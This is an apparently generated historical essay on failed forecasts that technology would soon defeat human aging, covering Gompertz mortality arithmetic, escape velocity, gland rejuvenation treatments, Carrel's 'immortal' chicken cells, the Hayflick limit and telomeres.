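# Predictions that new technology would soon defeat aging: the historical record and the claims made for AI

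## What defeating aging would mean, and how to score a forecast of it

Since the 1880s scientists, physicians and forecasters have repeatedly predicted that a new technology would soon slow, stop or reverse human aging. Before the Second World War the technology was extracts and grafts of animal glands. Later it was cell cultures and drugs meant to copy the effects of a sparse diet. Now it is artificial intelligence, which some of its developers expect to double the human lifespan. Aging is the gradual loss of function that makes a person more likely to fall ill and die with each passing year. Forecasters who predict its defeat often fail to distinguish between higher life expectancy, a longer maximum lifespan, slower aging and reversed aging.

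Life expectancy is the average age at which people would die if a given year's death rates applied throughout their lives. In reality death rates change during a person's life, and the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey (2004), in *Escape Velocity*, calls the underlying survival curve "a purely artificial construction". If death rates keep falling, people alive today will on average outlive the figure. Preventing deaths at any age raises life expectancy, so it can rise while people age exactly as they did before.

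Maximum lifespan is the greatest verified age that any member of a species has reached. Because a single person sets the human record, it depends on luck and on how many people survive to extreme old age, as well as on biology.

If aging slowed, the body would deteriorate at a lower rate, and an 80-year-old might have the arteries and the risk of dying that a 60-year-old has now. *Tragedy and delight*, an essay on the ethics of slowing aging, distinguishes between two results, much less age-related illness at any given age and longer life. The first is a gain in healthspan, the years a person spends in good health.

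Reversing aging would go further and return an old body to an earlier state. De Grey's 2004 article centers on the difference between slowing the build-up of molecular and cellular damage and repairing damage that has already built up. There are examples of both in laboratory animals. *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five*, an essay in favor of longevity research, reports that silencing a single gene nearly doubled the lifespan of worms, and that epigenetic reprogramming, the technique behind cloning, lengthened the remaining lives of animals that were already old.

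### Where the twentieth century's extra years came from

Most of the great rise in life expectancy during the twentieth century, the fact optimists cite most often, had little to do with aging. Saving a child adds far more years than saving an old person, because the child has more years left. The demographer James Vaupel illustrated this in *How Change in Age-Specific Mortality Affects Life Expectancy* by asking which decade of life would yield the most years if 100 deaths could be averted in it. The answer is the first. Suppose that one newborn in ten dies in infancy and the other nine live to 80 on average, so that life expectancy is 72. Preventing every infant death would raise it to 80 without lengthening any adult's life.

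Something like this happened in the rich countries. Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025), in *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, split the gains by age, using how long each cohort (people born in the same year) actually lived. In Switzerland, life expectancy rose by an average of 0.52 years per birth year between 1900 and 1938. Fewer deaths before age 40 accounted for 0.37 of that, or about 70 percent, including 0.24 from fewer deaths before age five. Improvements after 60 accounted for 0.11.

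The causes of death that became less common fit this pattern. According to *Hacking Aging*, an article on using medical data to extend life, the past century's fall in mortality was in deaths that do not depend on age, mostly from infection and violence, and was due mostly to medicine and sanitation. After about age 40, most of the risk of dying comes from age-related disease. Once few children die, saving more of them adds little to life expectancy. For the Swiss cohorts of 1939 to 2000, lower mortality under age five adds only 0.07 years of life expectancy per birth year, and Andrade and colleagues forecast a total gain of 0.20, well under half the earlier pace. Later in the century, older people also benefited from what *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* calls the cardiovascular revolution, the fall in deaths from heart disease and stroke. That was progress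 against particular diseases of old age, but the risk of dying still rises steeply with age.

### The Gompertz law

How steeply it climbs is the most useful single fact for judging a longevity forecast. In 1825 the British actuary Benjamin Gompertz observed that adult death rates rise by about the same proportion with every year of age. As a formula:

m(x) = a·exp(bx)

Here m(x) is the mortality rate, the chance of dying within a year at age x. The constant a sets the overall level and b sets how fast the rate grows. In humans b is about 0.087, so the risk rises roughly 9 percent with each year of age and doubles about every eight years (ln 2 / b). *Deciphering death*, a commentary on Gompertz's paper, recounts that the biophysicist George Sacher named this period the doubling time and used it to compare species.

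Gompertz's law fits the data for American men in 2010–2019 well, and from the age of 40 they lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale. *A unifying theory of aging and mortality* gives b as about 0.085 and a as about 0.000058 for these men. With those values, the yearly risk of death is about 1 in 250 at age 50 and 1 in 19 at age 80. *A Tale of Two Pathways to Gompertz Mortality* (2026) notes that the law is still a standard tool of life insurance and pension mathematics after two centuries.

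The formula needs two qualifications. First, some deaths, such as those from accidents, occur at any age, and demographers often add a constant c to cover them. *Male mortality rates mirror mortality rates of older females* uses this longer version, the Gompertz–Makeham model. Second, after about age 80 recorded death rates climb more slowly than the formula predicts, and some researchers think they eventually level off. *Late-life mortality is underestimated because of data errors* argues against this, for the reason in its title.

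### What it would take to live to 150

In a population with a life expectancy of 80 and a mortality rate that doubles with every eight years of age, halving the rate at every age would give everyone the risk of somebody eight years younger. This would be an unprecedented medical achievement, but it would raise life expectancy by only about eight years, to 88. On the same arithmetic, a 1 percent cut in mortality at every age adds about six weeks, or 0.14 percent of life expectancy. The demographer Nathan Keyfitz (1977), in *What Difference Would It Make If Cancer Were Eradicated?*, used real death rates instead of a formula and got 0.16 percent for American women and 0.21 percent for men in 1964, compared with about 0.3 percent for both sexes in 1930. The gain from each further cut had fallen as deaths became concentrated in old age.

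Reaching a life expectancy of 150 in the same way would mean moving the curve 70 years, which takes 8.75 halvings. Mortality at every age would have to fall by a factor of about 430 (2 to the power 8.75). An 80-year-old's yearly risk of dying would drop from about 1 in 20 to about 1 in 9,000, the level the formula gives for a ten-year-old. Accidents and violence would have to become rarer too.

The figure of 430 assumes that death rates keep doubling at ages nobody has reached. If they stopped rising at 105, a cut of about 25-fold would be enough, because a minority of survivors would live for a very long time and raise the average. The dispute over late-life data therefore affects how far away an average lifespan of 150 years is. Even a 25-fold cut means lowering death rates by 96 percent at every age.

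### The arithmetic of escape velocity

Some forecasters argue that defeating aging does not require a single leap. Longevity escape velocity is the point at which medicine adds at least one year of remaining life expectancy for each year that passes. De Grey, who popularized the idea, compared a person's prospects to jumping off a cliff wearing a jet pack, which only delays the landing unless its thrust is strong enough to prevent it.

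Under the Gompertz law, a person's risk of dying is multiplied by exp(b) with each year of age, an increase of about 9 percent. If medicine lowers mortality at every age by about 8 percent in the same year, the two changes cancel out and the person's risk stays the same. More generally, if mortality at every age falls at a rate r each year, an individual's risk grows as exp((b − r)x) instead of exp(bx). Escape velocity is r = b. De Grey put the requirement at about 10 percent a year because he assumed a slightly steeper mortality curve.

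Current progress is far slower. In *Why we've already cured ageing (if you're under 50)*, the science writer Andrew Steele (2026) puts the gain at "a couple of months" of life expectancy per year. If mortality fell evenly at all ages, that gain would correspond to a fall of about 1.5 percent a year. Escape velocity would therefore require mortality to fall five to six times as fast as it does now, for decades. At the present rate, progress only slows the doubling of an individual's risk of death from every eight years to about every nine and a half.

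Reaching the threshold would also affect people of different ages very differently, because each person's risk would freeze at its current level, which is high for an 80-year-old. The results for the model population are as follows.

| Age when the risk stops rising | Further years expected at today's rates | Further years expected if the risk never rises again |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 41 | about 660 |
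| 60 | 23 | about 116 |
| 80 | 10 | about 21 |

This is why dates matter so much in forecasts of escape velocity. A twenty-year delay lowers the life expectancy of people who were 40 at the start by more than 500 years.

### Slowing the rate itself

All of this changes the level of mortality but not b. Slowing aging would lower b, which has a much larger effect. If a stays the same and b is halved, the risk of dying doubles every 16 years, life expectancy goes from 80 to about 144, and an 80-year-old has the risk that a 40-year-old has today. A doubling time of just under 17 years, or a little under half the present rate of aging, gives a life expectancy of 150. Reaching 150 without changing b would take a 430-fold cut in mortality.

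Such a treatment would have to start at birth to double lifespan. If it began at 50 and halved b from then on, the average 50-year-old would live to about 100 instead of 82. That would still be the largest advance in the history of medicine, at least for adults.

A single treatment that reversed aging, returning a 60-year-old to the condition of a 40-year-old, would cut the risk of dying almost sixfold and add about 18 years of life. The risk would then rise again at the old pace. To hold it down, doctors would have to repeat the treatment, and it would have to work as well each time.

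A low b does not by itself show slow aging. *Swimming with Wealthy Sharks* (2018), a study of annuities and inequality, reports that mortality grows by only 5.6 percent per year of age among the poorest American men and 4.8 percent among the poorest women, against about 10 percent for the richest. Death rates grow more slowly among the poor because they are already high in middle age, not because the poor age more slowly, and by age 100 the rates of rich and poor are close. Evidence that a treatment slows aging therefore has to show a lower b without a higher starting death rate.

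### Why curing cancer adds about three years

Keyfitz showed in 1977 why curing a leading cause of death would not greatly lengthen life. Cancer then caused about 18 percent of American deaths, and a cure would have prevented some 350,000 deaths in its first year. But most of the people saved would have been old and still at risk from heart disease, stroke and the other causes of death in old age, a problem demographers call competing risks. Keyfitz calculated that eliminating cancer would have added 2.265 years to the life expectancy of American men, about 3 percent. Preventing a death from tuberculosis or childbirth added more years because those saved were young and could live for decades more.

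Later estimates agree. *United States life tables eliminating certain causes of death, 1999-2001* (2013), an official American report, puts a newborn's chance of eventually dying of heart disease at 31 percent and of cancer at 22 percent. Eliminating heart disease would add almost 4 years to life expectancy, and eliminating cancer a little more than 3. The Gompertz formula gives nearly the same answers. If a disease causes a share s of deaths at every age, removing it adds ln(1/(1 − s))/b years, which is 4.3 for heart disease and 2.9 for cancer. The small differences arise because cancer tends to kill people somewhat younger than heart disease does.

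Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Global patterns and trends in cancer-related premature death* that ending all cancer deaths between the ages of 30 and 69 would add 1.16 years worldwide and 1.44 years in the most developed countries. Competing risks can make a disease look worse as medicine improves. The demographer Vladimir Canudas-Romo and colleagues found that Americans lost more years of life to cancer in 2000 than in 1970, although cancer death rates had fallen.

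These calculations assume that the causes of death are independent. Keyfitz thought that people saved from cancer would probably be more prone to other diseases, which would make the true gains even smaller. If cancer and heart disease are both expressions of one underlying process, he added, then "the proper entity to attack is the process of aging itself". *Hacking Aging* makes the same case from newer data, which show that the incidence of cancer and of stroke doubles with age at nearly the same pace as mortality. This is the best argument for aging research. It is also a reason to be cautious about forecasts that infer very long lives from curing diseases, since preventing nine in ten deaths at every age would add only about 27 years to life expectancy.

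### Five questions for a forecast

To score a forecast, we first need to know what it predicted. An announcement that people will "live much longer" could refer to any of the four things above. The size of the claim also matters. The historian Ilia Stambler offers a rough scale in the introduction to *A History of Life-Extensionism in the Twentieth Century*, where moderate life-extensionists hope for lives of 100 to 120 years, radical ones hope for more, and immortalists see virtually no limit.

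A forecast also needs a date. A forecast of "soon" can never fail, and a forecast for the next century cannot fail while its author is alive. Conditions attached to a forecast are easier to overlook than its date. Many forecasters predict what will happen if governments or investors pay for the research, as de Grey did in 2004 when he asked for perhaps $100 million a year. If the money never arrives, the forecast has neither succeeded nor failed, though it may still be fair to ask whether the forecaster had good reason to expect the money.

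The fourth question is what measure would settle the matter. Deaths are the measure that counts, but data on human deaths take decades to collect, so researchers often report something quicker to measure. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that stands in for the outcome researchers care about, as bone density stands in for fractures. An aging clock is a statistical model that estimates biological age from blood proteins, chemical marks on DNA or other measurements. A treatment can improve either one without lengthening life. Mouse lifespan is also a substitute measure for human lifespan.

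The last question is what happened. The answer should cover both what the technology achieved and what it did not, because several failed routes to long life led to useful medicine. Scoring enough cases this way gives a base rate, which is how often something has happened among comparable past cases. The base rate depends on the reference class, the set of cases counted as comparable, and it is debatable whether gland grafts and AI belong in the same one.

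### Where things stand in December 2026

No trial has shown that any drug slows aging in people or lengthens the lives of those who have no disease for it to treat. Scientific American's *Radical Life-Extension Is Not around the Corner*, a 2016 column by Michael Shermer, quoted an admission to that effect from the SENS Research Foundation, whose purpose is to promote de Grey's program of repair. Steele's list of recent breakthroughs includes a gene editor that lowers cholesterol, insulin-producing cells grown from stem cells and a personalized vaccine against melanoma. Each targets a disease, so competing risks from other causes of death limit how much it can lengthen life.

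Jeanne Calment of France holds the record for the longest human lifespan. She died in August 1997 at the age of 122 years and 164 days, before most of the technologies that people now expect to break her record existed. Nobody else has verifiably reached 120. ABC News' *World's oldest living person celebrates 117th birthday* (2026) reported that the oldest living person, Ethel Caterham of the United Kingdom, turned 117 on August 21, 2026. She would have to live until February 2032 to pass Calment.

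## Gland extracts, gland grafts and sour milk, 1889 to the 1930s

On June 1, 1889, the neurologist Charles-Édouard Brown-Séquard told the Société de Biologie in Paris, of which he was president, that he had regained the strength of his younger years. He was 72 and had been injecting himself with liquid from the crushed testicles of dogs and guinea pigs. Sengoopta writes in *Secrets of Eternal Youth* that Brown-Séquard had grown frail and refused to accept this as natural for his age. For the next half century, other physicians and physiologists tried to restore youth through the glands.

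### Brown-Séquard's injections

Brown-Séquard had believed for twenty years that the testicles supply something that strengthens the nervous system, because men castrated in childhood and young men who had too much sex seemed weak in body and mind. In 1869 he told students in Paris that injecting semen into old men's veins might bring back signs of youth, if doctors could do it safely. According to *The Brown-Sequard Fluide Testiculaire* (1889), a report in a Buffalo medical journal, he tried this on a dozen old dogs in 1875 and succeeded with one.

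Brown-Séquard crushed a fresh testicle with a little distilled water, filtered the result and injected about a cubic centimeter under his skin. He did this ten times in three weeks, and some of the injections hurt for up to fifteen hours. Afterwards he could stand at his laboratory work for more than three hours, up from half an hour. *The Brown-Séquard "Elixir"* (1889), an editorial that quotes his paper in The Lancet, gives the average pull of his right forearm as about 34.5 kilograms before the first injection and 41 afterwards.

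Brown-Séquard did not promise a longer life. Loomis pointed out in *An Experimental Study of the Brown-Sequard Theory* (1889) that Brown-Séquard still thought the bodily changes of old age were irreversible, and that his new strength had faded after about four weeks without injections. Others made bigger claims. A New Zealand newspaper article, *The Elixir of Life* (1889), hailed a way of "extending the term of human life". Around 1891 a French follower, L.-H. Goizet, published a book whose title translates as "Life Prolonged by Means of the Brown-Séquard Method".

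Physicians in America began injecting patients almost at once, and some caused blood poisoning by using contaminated material. By October the drug company Parke, Davis was selling an injectable salt of spermine, which it believed to be the active ingredient. According to Lamb's history of American attitudes to old age, *The Age of Obsolescence* (2008), Paris newspapers raised money for an Institute of Rejuvenation. Doctors were soon treating many kinds of disease with extracts of animal organs, a practice called organotherapy.

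The first trials seemed to support his claims. A Paris doctor named Variot injected three weak men in their fifties and sixties without telling them what the liquid was, and all three improved, while two men who received water did not. In New York, Loomis injected ten men with an extract of ram's testicle. Three of the five hospital patients who knew nothing about the liquid felt stronger. Of the five men who knew the theory, only one felt better, and Loomis thought his gain "purely subjective". Loomis still concluded that the extract invigorated old men, but he gave nobody a dummy injection, so he could not separate the extract's effect from that of a doctor's attention or normal changes in the men's illnesses.

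Within four years the method had lost most of its supporters. The Buffalo neurologist William Krauss reviewed the evidence in 1893 in *What the Newer Therapeutic Procedures Have Done for Neurology*. He reported that the French neurologist Charles Féré had treated nine patients and helped none. A doctor in Warsaw who treated twelve saw pain, abscesses and fever, and put any improvement down to suggestion. Another physician compared two rival brands of brain extract, an offshoot of the method, with a mixture of borax, glycerine and water, and found all three equally useless. Krauss also noticed that the early reports had looked so good because many doctors disliked publishing their failures and many editors disliked printing articles that hurt their advertisers.

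### What the extract contained

More than a century later, Cussons, Walsh and colleagues in Australia remade the extract for *Brown-Séquard revisited* (2002). They followed the original recipe as closely as they could, using testicles from five healthy dogs castrated at a veterinary surgery. A one-milliliter injection contained about 112 nanograms of testosterone on average. At the rate he injected the dog extract, Brown-Séquard received about 186 nanograms a day. A healthy man's body makes about 6 milligrams a day, some 30,000 times as much.

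The result is expected, because the testicles release testosterone into the blood as they make it and store very little. Testosterone also barely dissolves in water, the only solvent Brown-Séquard used. The concentration varied twentyfold among the five dogs, but even the strongest extract was thousands of times too weak.

Cussons and colleagues concluded that Brown-Séquard's recovery was a placebo effect, an improvement that comes from expecting a treatment to work. That is the most likely explanation, though the chemistry rules out only testosterone as the cause. Some of the gain in grip could also have come from practice with the measuring device. Brown-Séquard had raised the possibility that he was imagining the effects, and he asked other physiologists to repeat the experiment to find out.

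### Steinach's operation

Eugen Steinach, a physiologist in Vienna, thought an old man could get the missing substance from his own body. The testicle contains tissue that makes sperm. Interstitial cells in the gaps in this tissue make hormones, the chemical messengers that glands release into the blood. When Steinach transplanted testicles into castrated rats, the sperm-making tissue withered and the interstitial cells multiplied. Some of the rats developed stronger male characteristics than normal males had.

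Steinach reasoned that tying off the vas deferens, the tube that carries sperm out of the testicle, would do the same. Trapped secretions would build up pressure, the delicate sperm-making tissue would die back, and the hardier interstitial cells would spread and make more hormone. The operation was essentially a vasectomy. Steinach and the urologist Robert Lichtenstern first performed it on a man in 1918, according to *Injection, Ligation and Transplantation* (Miller and Fulmer, 2007). For women, Steinach proposed X-raying the ovaries.

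Steinach's evidence was the renewed vigor of old animals, including an 18-year-old dog photographed before and after the operation, and later the reports of patients. He never put a number of years on his promise, and he scaled it down over time. Early press reports quoted him as saying "I can transform old people into young ones." He later said only that "within modest limits the process of becoming senile can be influenced", and he spoke of "reactivation" instead of rejuvenation.

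The operation stayed popular for about twenty years. Sigmund Freud and the poet W. B. Yeats both had it. Yeats credited it with a "second puberty" and wrote some of his most admired poems afterwards. He died in 1939, aged 73. Gertrude Atherton, who had taken Steinach's treatment herself, wrote *Black Oxen*, a novel about a 58-year-old countess who looks under thirty after the treatment. It was the bestselling American novel of 1923.

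According to Lamb, gland treatments went out of fashion in the 1930s, when it had become clear that they did not work. Steinach's operation was a form of vasectomy. Millions of men have since had vasectomies for contraception, and they age like everyone else.

### Voronoff's grafts

The surgeon Serge Voronoff, who left Russia at 18 to study medicine in Paris, preferred to graft a new gland. As a young doctor in Egypt he had seen eunuchs who seemed to age early, and he came to see the sex glands as a battery that supplies the body with energy. Stambler's *Reductionism and holism in the history of aging and longevity research* quotes his ambition to build up "a stock of spare parts for the human machine".

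Voronoff's animal experiments were better designed than Brown-Séquard's test on himself. In May 1918 he grafted testicular tissue from a young goat into an old one that could hardly stand. Two months later the old goat seemed young and vigorous. It weakened when Voronoff removed the graft and recovered when he put in another. Removing and restoring a treatment is a good way to test whether it causes an effect. In a second experiment, an old, trembling ram fathered a lamb after receiving a graft. As Voronoff admitted, old rams sometimes still have live sperm, so the lamb did not show that the ram was younger. He also worked with only a few animals, knew which ones he had treated and judged their vigor himself.

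Serge Voronoff first grafted chimpanzee tissue into a man on June 12, 1920, stitching slices of testicle about two centimeters long inside the patient's scrotum. By his own account, the grafts secreted hormone for one to two years before scar tissue replaced them. Surgeons now know that the immune system attacks tissue from another species, so the grafts probably failed much sooner.

Of the gland doctors with scientific standing, Voronoff made the boldest forecasts. He predicted that grafting would become routine and that "human life may be extended much beyond the present limits". Newspapers reported that he believed nature meant people to live to 140. By 1940 he denied ever claiming "entirely to suppress old age" and said only that he had considerably reduced its power.

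Serge Voronoff had reportedly grafted ape tissue into 2,000 people before he died in 1951, and by the 1930s surgeons were doing the operation in countries as far apart as Chile and India. The demand for apes was so great that France banned monkey hunting in its colonies. In America, surgeons used human glands. Frank Lydston of Chicago implanted a dead man's testicle in himself in 1914 and said that such grafts lengthened life. He died in 1923, in his mid-sixties. In 1922, Leo Stanley, the physician at San Quentin prison in California, published results from 1,000 implants.

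Frauds also made money from the fashion. John Brinkley, who had bought his medical diploma, charged $750 to implant goat glands and operated on more than 16,000 people over his career. Kansas revoked his license in 1930, and in 1933 he moved his hospital to Texas. Morris Fishbein, editor of the Journal of the American Medical Association, campaigned against him for years. Fishbein found no proof that Brinkley or the respectable surgeons had made anyone younger.

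With so many patients, the grafters could have tested their claim by counting deaths for a few years. In the previous section's model population, about 27 of every 2,000 men aged 65 die each year. If a graft made those men twenty years younger, about five would die. The difference would have been easier to see in the 1920s, when death rates were higher. Stambler reports that the grafters never produced conclusive evidence of longer life.

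### The deficiency argument

Brown-Séquard, Steinach and Voronoff all argued that the sex glands make a vital substance, that the supply falls with age, and that restoring it would restore youth. Lamb describes how this led the public in the 1920s to see aging as a "deficiency disease".

The argument was reasonable at the time because gland extracts had just worked against other diseases. People whose thyroid gland fails develop myxedema, a disease with swelling, hair loss and low body temperature. The English physician George Murray treated it successfully with injections of thyroid extract, and other doctors then found that patients could eat sheep's thyroid instead. In 1921 Frederick Banting and Charles Best isolated insulin, which brought some diabetics back from comas. Alexis Carrel's report that he could keep chicken tissue alive in a flask for years also made it easier to believe that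 an old body could be renewed.

In myxedema, however, one missing substance causes the whole disease, and patients recover when they get it back. The gland doctors had no evidence that aging worked the same way. A hormone may decline because the body is aging, in which case replacing it would correct only the problems that the shortage itself causes. Their main example, eunuchs castrated in boyhood, was also misleading, because these men never go through normal male development, while aging men develop normally and then decline.

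A proper test became possible in the mid-1930s, when chemists identified testosterone, work that earned the 1939 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Doctors could now give testosterone itself, in doses thousands of times larger than Brown-Séquard's. It does help men whose bodies make too little of it because of disease, and levels also fall with age, as the gland doctors had supposed. But a 2002 review by Cussons and colleagues found that randomized trials in healthy elderly men had shown no convincing benefit for strength, well-being or sexual function.

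Much of the work behind the failed forecast was still useful. Steinach's animal experiments helped show that the testicle's production of hormones was separate from its production of sperm. Miller and Fulmer note that many historians think Brown-Séquard's injections prompted Murray's work on the thyroid, and they trace the discovery of testosterone to the search for rejuvenation. *Testosterone*, an article in the Medical Journal of Australia, credits that discovery with ending the rejuvenation "quackery" of Brown-Séquard, Steinach and Voronoff.

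### Metchnikoff's sour milk

Élie Metchnikoff blamed aging on poisoning. He was a vice director of the Pasteur Institute in Paris, shared the 1908 Nobel Prize in medicine for his work on immunity, and coined the word "gerontology" for the study of aging. He studied tissues under the microscope and divided the body into "noble" elements, such as the working cells of the heart and brain, and harmful ones. The harmful ones included phagocytes, cells that swallow microbes and debris. He thought phagocytes also devour the noble cells as people age, and that bacteria that rot food in the gut add to the damage by releasing poisons.

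He therefore recommended a diet rich in lactic acid, the acid in sour milk, to stop the putrefaction in the gut. The French chemist Édouard Robin had already suggested in 1858 that lactic acid could prolong life, but he believed that old bodies clog up with minerals and that the acid would dissolve them.

Metchnikoff hoped for what he called orthobiosis, which Stambler describes as a radically prolonged life. His forecast was harder to test than those of the gland doctors. Graft patients expected to feel stronger within weeks, but someone who started drinking sour milk at 50 would have to wait decades for a result, and even then could not know how long he would have lived without it. Metchnikoff died in 1916 at 71, which proves little either way. Probiotic diets, meant to improve gut bacteria, descend from his theory and are still popular, but nobody has shown that they lengthen human life.

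By the late 1930s many researchers had stopped promising rejuvenation. Stambler finds that those in France turned to basic research because they thought that aging was too complicated to treat until scientists understood it, and that treatments might follow in the distant future.

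## From immortal cells to immortal bodies: Carrel's cultures and telomerase

While surgeons were grafting glands, tissue culture gave people another reason to expect very long lives. Early in 1912 Alexis Carrel, a French surgeon at the Rockefeller Institute for Medical Research in New York, was growing tissue from a chicken embryo's heart in glass vessels, and it showed no sign of aging. Many people concluded that if cells could live forever with the right care, a whole body could too. Forecasters reached the same conclusion in the 1990s after experiments with an enzyme called telomerase. Carrel's evidence about cells turned out to be wrong and the telomerase evidence was right, but the forecasts failed both times.

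### Carrel's chicken heart

Carrel (1912), in *On the Permanent Life of Tissues Outside of the Organism*, reported that he had kept connective tissue alive for more than two months. His oldest cultures were still growing actively at 85 days, and some heart fragments were still beating in their third month. He wrote only that longer experiments might solve "the problem of permanent life of tissues in vitro", meaning outside the body. He won the Nobel Prize in medicine that year for his surgical work, and his standing protected the claim from challenge.

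His colleague Albert Ebeling tended the cells for most of the next 34 years, feeding them with an extract of chicken embryos. Hayflick (1998), in *A Brief History of the Mortality and Immortality of Cultured Cells*, recounts that a New York newspaper asked about the cells every New Year and in 1940 printed a premature obituary for them. Ebeling remarked that if he had kept all the cells, they would have outweighed the Sun. He threw the culture away in 1946, two years after Carrel died.

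Writers almost immediately extended Carrel's results from cultured cells to the whole body. In an essay from about 1912, republished in 2016, R. Legendre argued that people age and die because the blood fails to remove all the waste their tissues produce, and that life might last indefinitely if scientists could wash the tissues inside a living person as Carrel washed his cultures. *Should We Die?*, a 1921 article in a New Zealand newspaper, argued that a body free of infection and perfectly fed would stay young forever, but conceded that nobody could ever meet those conditions. Two years later, The Opunake Times promised that death would be "vanquished" once a process or potion did for all of a man's cells what the laboratory did for one.

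According to Ramakrishnan, in *Immortality was 'scientifically proven' in 1910s. But cancer cells compromised the study*, a 1921 editorial in Scientific American suggested that most people might soon expect to live to 100 and asked, "And if a hundred, why not a thousand?" Popular Science's *100 years ago, scientists predicted we'd live to 1,000 years old* describes a summer 1925 article in the magazine by John E. Lodge, who thought scientists might halt aging by replacing worn-out enzymes, transplanting organs or manipulating a "vital spark". Lodge also pointed to the rising average lifespan, though that rise came mostly from fewer deaths among the young. American life expectancy has risen from 58 years to 78.4 since then.

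Lodge gave no date, but an unnamed "serious scientist" did in a January 1926 newspaper item, reprinted in Gizmodo's *200 Years Old in 2000 A.D*. The scientist predicted that in the year 2000 the average life would last 100 years and many people would live to 200. In 2000, American life expectancy was about 77 and nobody had lived past 122.

Carrel did not share these hopes. Time's *Race Improvement* quoted him in 1928 calling the cell immortal and asking why doctors could not renew the body's fluids in the same way. He answered that a body with specialized, interdependent parts will always age, and that death comes with having a brain. Time's *No Rejuvenation* reported in 1931 that he expected scientists to learn how to slow aging but not to reverse it. By late 1935 he was a little more hopeful. *Postponement of Death*, a newspaper report of a lecture he gave in New York, reported his prediction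 that science might one day delay death for a long time, perhaps through suspended animation.

The American biologist Raymond Pearl argued in his 1922 book *The Biology of Death* that immortal cells did not imply immortal bodies. He accepted that cells in culture would apparently live forever. But in a body, he wrote, each organ depends on the others, and specialized organs have lost much of their power to replace damaged parts. When one fails, it brings down the rest. Pearl quoted the physiologist Jacques Loeb, who also thought that immortal cells were compatible with mortal bodies. Loeb suspected that some cells slowly release a substance that harms a vital organ, or consume or destroy a substance the organ needs.

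### The Hayflick limit

In 1958 Leonard Hayflick, a young biologist in Philadelphia, began looking for viruses that cause human cancer. He needed normal cells to expose to tumor extracts, so he grew connective-tissue cells from human fetuses. They grew well for about ten months and then stopped dividing. Other laboratories had seen cultures die, but biologists in the 1950s blamed such failures on poor technique, according to *Simple Detection Methods for Senescent Cells*. Hayflick doubted this because the same technician was feeding all his cultures from the same pool of liquid, yet only the oldest stopped dividing, after 40 to 60 doublings.

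He and the geneticist Paul Moorhead then mixed equal numbers of male cells that had doubled 40 times and female cells that had doubled 20 times. After another 20 doublings, only female cells remained. A virus, a poison or a missing nutrient in the dish should have affected both, so the cause lay inside the cells. Cells that had been frozen and thawed also completed whatever remained of their 50 or so doublings.

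One alternative was that each cell started with a stock of some essential molecule that it could not make in culture, and that the stock ran out as cells divided. Hayflick ruled this out with arithmetic. The original cell would have needed 2 to the power 50 copies, or about 1.1 quadrillion, for one to remain in each cell after 50 halvings. Even if the molecule were as light as hydrogen, that many copies would weigh three times as much as the cell.

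Hayflick and Moorhead were still afraid to publish. They predicted when their young cultures would stop dividing and sent some to several of the experts who doubted them. The experts called at the predicted time to report that the cells had stopped. The journal that had printed Carrel's 1912 paper nevertheless rejected theirs. Its editor, the future Nobel laureate Peyton Rous, wrote that "cells inherently capable of multiplying will do so indefinitely" in the right conditions. *Blue period*, a 2026 review, adds that Rous called the proposed link to aging "rash". Another journal published the paper in 1961, and biologists now call the maximum number of times a cell population can double the Hayflick limit.

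Carrel's mistake had shaped research for nearly five decades, according to *Cellular senescence*, another 2026 review. Because biologists thought cells were immortal, those who studied aging looked for its causes outside the cell, for example in radiation or stress. *No Time to Age* notes that August Weismann had predicted a limit to cell division in the nineteenth century, but Carrel's result seemed to refute him.

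Hayflick suggested that cells reaching their limit were undergoing aging at the cellular level. In 1965 he found that cells from older donors doubled fewer times than fetal cells. The limit also differs between species, and *Management of multicellular senescence and oxidative stress* gives about 15 doublings for mouse cells. None of this showed that people die because their cells run out of divisions, and fifty doublings of a single cell would produce about thirty times as many cells as an adult body contains.

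Manufacturers have used WI-38, one of Hayflick's fetal cell strains, or similar strains to make vaccines against polio, rubella, chickenpox and rabies.

### How the chicken cells lasted 34 years

Normal chicken cells cannot divide indefinitely, as Carrel reported his did. In *Flaws in Alexis Carrel's method of producing 'immortal' cells*, the biologist Hayflick recalls that his colleague Jan Pontén never got them past 15 or 20 doublings. At one doubling every two or three days, they would reach that limit in less than two months.

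Hayflick attributes the culture's survival to new cells that Carrel's laboratory kept adding by accident. Technicians prepared fresh embryo extract every few days and spun it in a centrifuge to remove cells, but Carrel never stated the speed, and some living cells may have remained. The best evidence is a story that Raymond Parker, a tissue-culture expert from Toronto, told Hayflick in the 1960s. While visiting Carrel's laboratory decades earlier, Parker had suggested making the extract in batches and refrigerating it. When the laboratory tried this, the immortal culture began to fail. Carrel concluded that cold destroyed the nutrients, but ordinary refrigeration also kills loose cells. The story is secondhand, and Hayflick told it some 45 years after he heard it, but it fits what biologists know about chicken cells.

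The historian Jan Witkowski suspected that technicians deliberately added cells to please Carrel. Witkowski's evidence, as Jiang reports in *Reassessment of Carrel's Immortal Tissue Culture Experiments*, was that in 1930 a technician told a visiting student, Ralph Buchsbaum, that they would "add a few embryo cells now and then". The cells could also have become immortal by mutating, but Witkowski thought this unlikely because they looked normal and chicken cells rarely mutate in this way. Titia de Lange, a biologist at Carrel's institution, now Rockefeller University, has proposed that tumor cells from a neighboring laboratory got into the flasks. Jiang concluded in 2009 that the cause was still unknown.

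### How telomeres count divisions

The counter that Hayflick had inferred turned out to be at the ends of the chromosomes, the long strands of DNA that carry a cell's genes. Before a cell divides, an enzyme copies each strand but cannot copy the very end, so each new strand is slightly shorter than the old one. Alexey Olovnikov, a Russian biologist, worked this out after a lecture on Hayflick's findings, while waiting for a train in the Moscow subway. He pictured the enzyme as a train that copies the track ahead of it but not the piece underneath it. Olovnikov proposed that chromosomes end in stretches of DNA that contain no genes and can be lost without harming the cell.

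These stretches are the telomeres, which in human cells consist of the sequence TTAGGG repeated thousands of times. Calvin Harley, Carol Greider and others found that telomeres lose about 50 letters of DNA with each doubling. Over 50 doublings that would come to about 2,500 letters, which agrees with the 2,000 to 3,000 they measured over a culture's whole life. The biologist Gregg Morin told the reporter David Leff that telomeres are 10,000 to 15,000 letters long at birth and 5,000 or 6,000 in people in their eighties. When a telomere becomes too short, the cell stops dividing.

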